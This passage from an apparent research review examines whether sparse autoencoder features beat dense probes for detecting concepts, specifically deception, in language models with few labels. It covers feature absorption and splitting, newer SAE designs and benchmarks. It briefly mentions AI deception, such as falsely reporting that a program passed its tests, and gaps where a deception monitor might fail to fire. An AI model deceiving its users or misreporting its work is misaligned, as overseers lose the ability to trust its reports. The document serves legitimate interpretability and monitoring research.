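Lost information is also a poor explanation for the results with few labels. With up to 1,024 training examples, the better of two SAE probes had an average AUC 0.015 below that of the dense probe. If lost information lowers AUC by about that much at every training size, it would not have hidden a large advantage at ten examples. Moustafa and colleagues' lie detectors also did about as well on SAE features as on activations. The loss may matter more under distribution shift, where Google DeepMind found that probes on SAE reconstructions did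 noticeably worse.

### Split and absorbed concepts

An SAE can keep all the information about a concept and still make the concept harder to find. Chanin and colleagues studied this using the first letter of each token, a concept for which they knew every correct label. For each letter, they compared a dense probe with the SAE feature most similar to that probe. No SAE performed as well as the dense probes.

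One reason is feature splitting, in which several features each cover part of one concept. In a Gemma Scope SAE for the first layer of Gemma-2-2B, one feature responds to tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another to those that start with an uppercase "L". Detecting the letter in either case requires both features. Splitting raises the number of relevant features, but each remains easy to recognise.

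Feature absorption is harder to notice. In an SAE for layer 3, with 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 seems to represent "starts with S" and detects such tokens with an F1 score of 0.81. But it is inactive on the token "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, is active instead. The direction of feature 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the dense probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's. But feature 1085 is about five times as strong on this token as feature 6510 would be, so it contributes roughly as much of the "starts with S" direction.

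Chanin and colleagues checked that the model relies on this contribution. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and set feature 1085 to zero. This affected the model's preference for the right letter far more than removing any other feature did, but it no longer had a significant effect when they first removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction.

Chanin and colleagues used a toy model to show that the pressure towards sparsity causes absorption. They generated activations from four known concepts with directions at right angles. Concept A was present in 25% of activations and B in 5%. When the concepts were independent, the SAE recovered all four. When B appeared only together with A, just as the word "short" always starts with S, the SAE learned a feature for A that switched off whenever B was present, and a second feature whose direction was the sum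 of the directions of A and B.

| | Active when only A is present (20%) | Active when A and B are present (5%) | Average number active |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature per concept | A | A and B | 0.30 |
| After absorption | A | A+B combined | 0.25 |

Both solutions reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the second uses fewer active features, so training pushes the autoencoder toward it. Chanin and colleagues also prove that absorption lowers the training loss in this setting.

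In the toy model, the feature for A misses a fifth of the cases of A. Even if it is never active on negatives, its AUC is only 0.9, because the missed cases tie with the negatives, and no threshold above zero catches more than 80% of positives. A dense probe avoids this problem because A's direction is present in every case. An SAE probe can make up the difference by adding the combined feature, but only if the labelled examples include a case where that feature is active. Five random positives have a 33% chance of including no such case. If 20 specific features had each absorbed 1% of the cases instead, five positives would reveal only one of those features on average.

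A general feature for misleading the user could fail to activate on some kinds of deception, such as false reports that a program has passed its tests. Chanin and colleagues found absorption, which causes such gaps, in every language model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. They name deceptive behaviour as a case where the gaps would matter.

It is less clear how much absorption and splitting contributed to the results on the 113 tasks. SAE probes with 128 features have room for several specific features as well as a general one, yet they did not improve average performance. SAE width also made little difference on these tasks, although wider SAEs tend to split concepts more. But the width tests used up to 1,024 examples, which is enough to find the features that a concept is split into, whereas a probe trained on ten examples could miss most of them.

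### Newer designs and more training data

If faults in SAEs were the main obstacle, better SAEs should give better probes. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this with eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using SAEs with 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. For each design, they averaged the AUC over all tasks and kept the best result among several sparsity levels (L0). With plenty of labels and 16 features per probe, newer designs did slightly better, but the trend was not statistically significant and was much smaller than the spread of the results. When labels were few, unbalanced or wrong, newer designs showed at most a possible slight improvement.

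Newer SAEs reconstruct activations better at the same sparsity, but *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* concludes that reconstruction may be a poor guide to usefulness. It suggests training SAEs directly for performance on practical tasks, even if they reconstruct slightly less well.

More training data doesn't seem to be a simple remedy either. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on between 5 million and 500 million tokens. More data hardly changed the accuracy of probes on a single feature and didn't consistently reduce absorption, but it changed the features a great deal. For one SAE design on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens closely matched features learned from 500 million, compared with 29% of those learned from 50 million. SAEs can therefore get similar probing scores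 with largely different features, and whether an SAE has a good feature for deception may depend on the training run.

Probing scores may depend little on what the SAE has learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with baselines in which the feature directions or activation patterns are random. On sparse probing, the baselines scored 0.69 and the trained SAEs 0.72. With thousands of candidates and enough labels, a probe can apparently find useful features even among random ones. Trained SAEs could still have an advantage with ten labels, because finding useful features in a random collection should then be much harder, but a good score on the standard probing test is weak evidence of that advantage.

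### SAEs tested on known features

The artificial activations in *SynthSAEBench* are built from 16,384 known concepts, each with its own direction in a 768-dimensional space. Each activation contains about 34 of them. Many concepts form hierarchies, in which a specific concept like "golden retriever" can appear only together with a general one like "dog". Every concept is a linear direction by construction, so an SAE's failure to find one can't be due to how a language model represents it.

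The SAEs had 4,096 features and trained on 200 million activations. The benchmark treats each feature as a detector for the concept it matches best. The Matryoshka SAE was the most accurate design. It trains nested subsets of its features to reconstruct the activation on their own, which encourages it to keep general concepts intact. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one after another, reconstructed the activations best but were poor detectors. *SynthSAEBench* therefore blames the design and training of current SAEs.

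Dense probes detected the concepts better than the SAE features did, but only after training on a very large labelled set. An SAE feature needs only enough labels to identify it, so with ten labels it might well beat a dense probe. The larger problem for rare concepts is that the SAEs have too few features. With 4,096 features for 16,384 concepts, at least three quarters of the concepts can't have one of their own. The benchmark's SAEs are this narrow on purpose, on the assumption that language models also have more concepts than their SAEs have features.

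Barin-Pacela and colleagues' experiments, which found that SAEs learn the wrong directions, also suggest that this problem is hard to fix. With 100 concepts, classical sparse coding recovered the concepts almost perfectly from 1,000 unlabelled examples, but with 5,000 concepts it learned poor directions, like the SAEs. When the researchers supplied the true directions, a classifier trained on the resulting codes was about 97% accurate on new combinations of concepts at every size they tested. Much better features are possible in principle, but neither method could learn them at a scale close to that of a language model.

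### Features for passages instead of tokens

Most SAEs learn to reconstruct one token's activation at a time, which rewards features for wording and formatting as much as those for meaning. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on the average activation of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. Their "Mean-Chunk" SAE reconstructs this average, while the "Cross-Chunk" SAE predicts the average of a neighbouring passage from the same document, which favours information that the two passages share. A third SAE combines both tasks. They compared these three with two token-level SAEs. All five have 65,536 features and were trained on Qwen3.5-9B-Base activations from the same billion tokens.

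In one of their tests, probes were trained to assign arXiv papers to one of eight subject areas using 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 64 or 256 labelled papers per area, with five random selections at each size. Cross-Chunk had the highest average accuracy across these sizes. It also correctly classified 82.9% of papers from 2023 or later, more than any of the other four.

In this comparison, Cross-Chunk features were better than token-level features when labels were few. Wang and colleagues did not test whether they are also better than dense activations for classification, and used dense activations as a baseline only for document retrieval. A paper's subject is also evident throughout its text, so averaging over a passage loses little information about it, but averaging would lose more information about a single false sentence in a long report.

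Another of their tests is more encouraging for detecting deception. They looked for features that detect backtracking, where a text revises an earlier plan, and then rewrote the passages without cue words such as "wait". The best Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of the rewritten passages, while the token-level features detected fewer than 5%. The test put the token-level SAEs at a disadvantage, because the rewriting removed the words their features had responded to. But deception has no fixed wording, so a feature for it would also have to respond to what a passage does rather than to particular words.

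### Using labels to train the SAE

An SAE might also find the right concepts more reliably if it knew what to look for. Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026), in *ClasSAE*, use class labels while training the SAE. Each feature *i* has a learned affinity *M* between 0 and 1 for each class *c*. The affinities have a fixed total, so features can't claim every class. For an example of class *c*, training computes

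$$s_c = \frac{1}{k}\sum_i p_i\,M_{ic}$$

where *k* is the number of active features and *p* is close to 1 for the active ones and close to 0 for the rest. The score *s* is roughly the share of active features that belong to the example's class. Training lowers the reconstruction error and raises this score at the same time, so the labels influence both the features and their assignment to classes. Stępień and colleagues tested the method on image representations with the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. The trained SAE can predict an image's class from its active features and their affinities, without a separate classifier.

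Training the SAE with labels no longer tests whether features learned without labels reduce the number of labelled examples a classifier needs. With only five examples of deception, such an SAE could assign to deception any feature peculiar to those five, just as a probe can. The method would make more sense if a team had many labelled examples of something related, such as lies told on request. The team could train the SAE with those labels, then train a probe on the resulting features using its few examples of spontaneous lies. Whether this works would depend on how much the model's internal representations of the two kinds of lie have in common.

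### Would a perfect SAE help?

Kantamneni and colleagues concede that even probes trained on a model's true features might have only a mild advantage over dense probes. They suggest testing this on small models whose true features are known, such as models trained on board games.

In the comments on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Till made a stronger version of this point, arguing that even an ideal SAE could still lose on the 113 tasks. Such an SAE would find every feature at a layer in its most basic form, with exactly the right direction and no reconstruction error. Till gave two reasons, besides objecting to the use of one layer for every task.

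The first possible explanation is that the model may not represent some concepts linearly at any layer. Till tentatively gave the example of whether the second half of a text follows logically from the first, which a model might not work out unless the prompt asks. An SAE can't have a feature for something the model hasn't represented, while a dense probe can still combine many weakly related directions. This explanation fits the success of prompted probing, which adds a question about the concept after the text. But the question could also just be moving existing information to the last token.

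The second explanation is that a concept may consist of many basic features. An SAE probe that keeps only a few of them will miss most of the concept, and a better SAE might make this worse by breaking concepts into smaller parts.

Till concluded that the results provide little evidence about using SAEs to discover how a model works, but should matter to anyone planning to use them for probing with few labels. One respondent agreed about discovery but still saw the results as bad news, suggesting that SAEs may capture the model's own concepts and "not the things we want", which would make them much less useful in practice.

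The evidence is mixed on whether deception corresponds to a single feature. OpenAI's "toxic persona" feature shows that a broad tendency to misbehave can correspond closely to one feature. But strategic deception is a more demanding concept, and researchers defined it without looking at how models work, so a model could deceive without representing deception as a single concept.

Even with a perfect SAE, it would be hard to choose the right features from a few labels. This may be an important reason why SAE probes do badly under distribution shift. It is less clear how much this difficulty matters when the test examples resemble the training examples, because the small-sample comparisons don't show whether the probe chose the wrong features or the SAE lacked the right ones.

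### How many labels does a dense probe need?

SAE features can only save labels that a dense probe would otherwise need. The classical margin bound already suggests that thousands of dimensions don't necessarily require thousands of labels, and a calculation by the author shows how much room this could leave. Take a dense probe that simply uses the difference between the two class averages as its direction. Suppose that the classes differ by δ standard deviations along the concept's direction, that activations vary equally and independently in *D* directions, and that there are *n* examples per class. The probe's AUC on new examples is then about

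$$\text{AUC} \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta^2}{\sqrt{2\,(\delta^2 + 2D/n)}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The term 2*D*/*n* is the noise that the probe picks up from having few examples. With δ = 4, a feature that matched the concept's direction exactly would have an AUC of 0.998. The dense probe does as follows:

| Directions of variation, *D* | AUC, 5 examples per class | AUC, 50 examples per class |
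|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| 3,584 | 0.62 | 0.81 |

If activations varied equally in all 3,584 dimensions, a perfect feature would be far better than a dense probe with five examples per class, and still clearly better with 50. If they varied mainly in 50 directions, a perfect feature could add at most about 0.03 with five examples per class, and the imperfections of a real SAE could easily cancel that gain.

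Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, so *D* is a weighted count of directions rather than the full number of dimensions. A direction with half the variance of the concept's own direction counts as a quarter of a direction, and one with twice the variance counts as four. *D* is therefore smaller for concepts that stand out more in the activations. This would explain why SAE probes add so little on easy tasks such as detecting a common phrase, where a dense probe does just as well even though a single feature matches the concept almost exactly.

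It isn't known how many dimensions a dense probe must search to detect deception. Yoo and Skapars detected several kinds of deception with dense probes restricted to 100 directions, which suggests that the number may not be in the thousands. But they trained those probes on labelled examples of each kind, so the result doesn't show how well the probes would do with only five examples.
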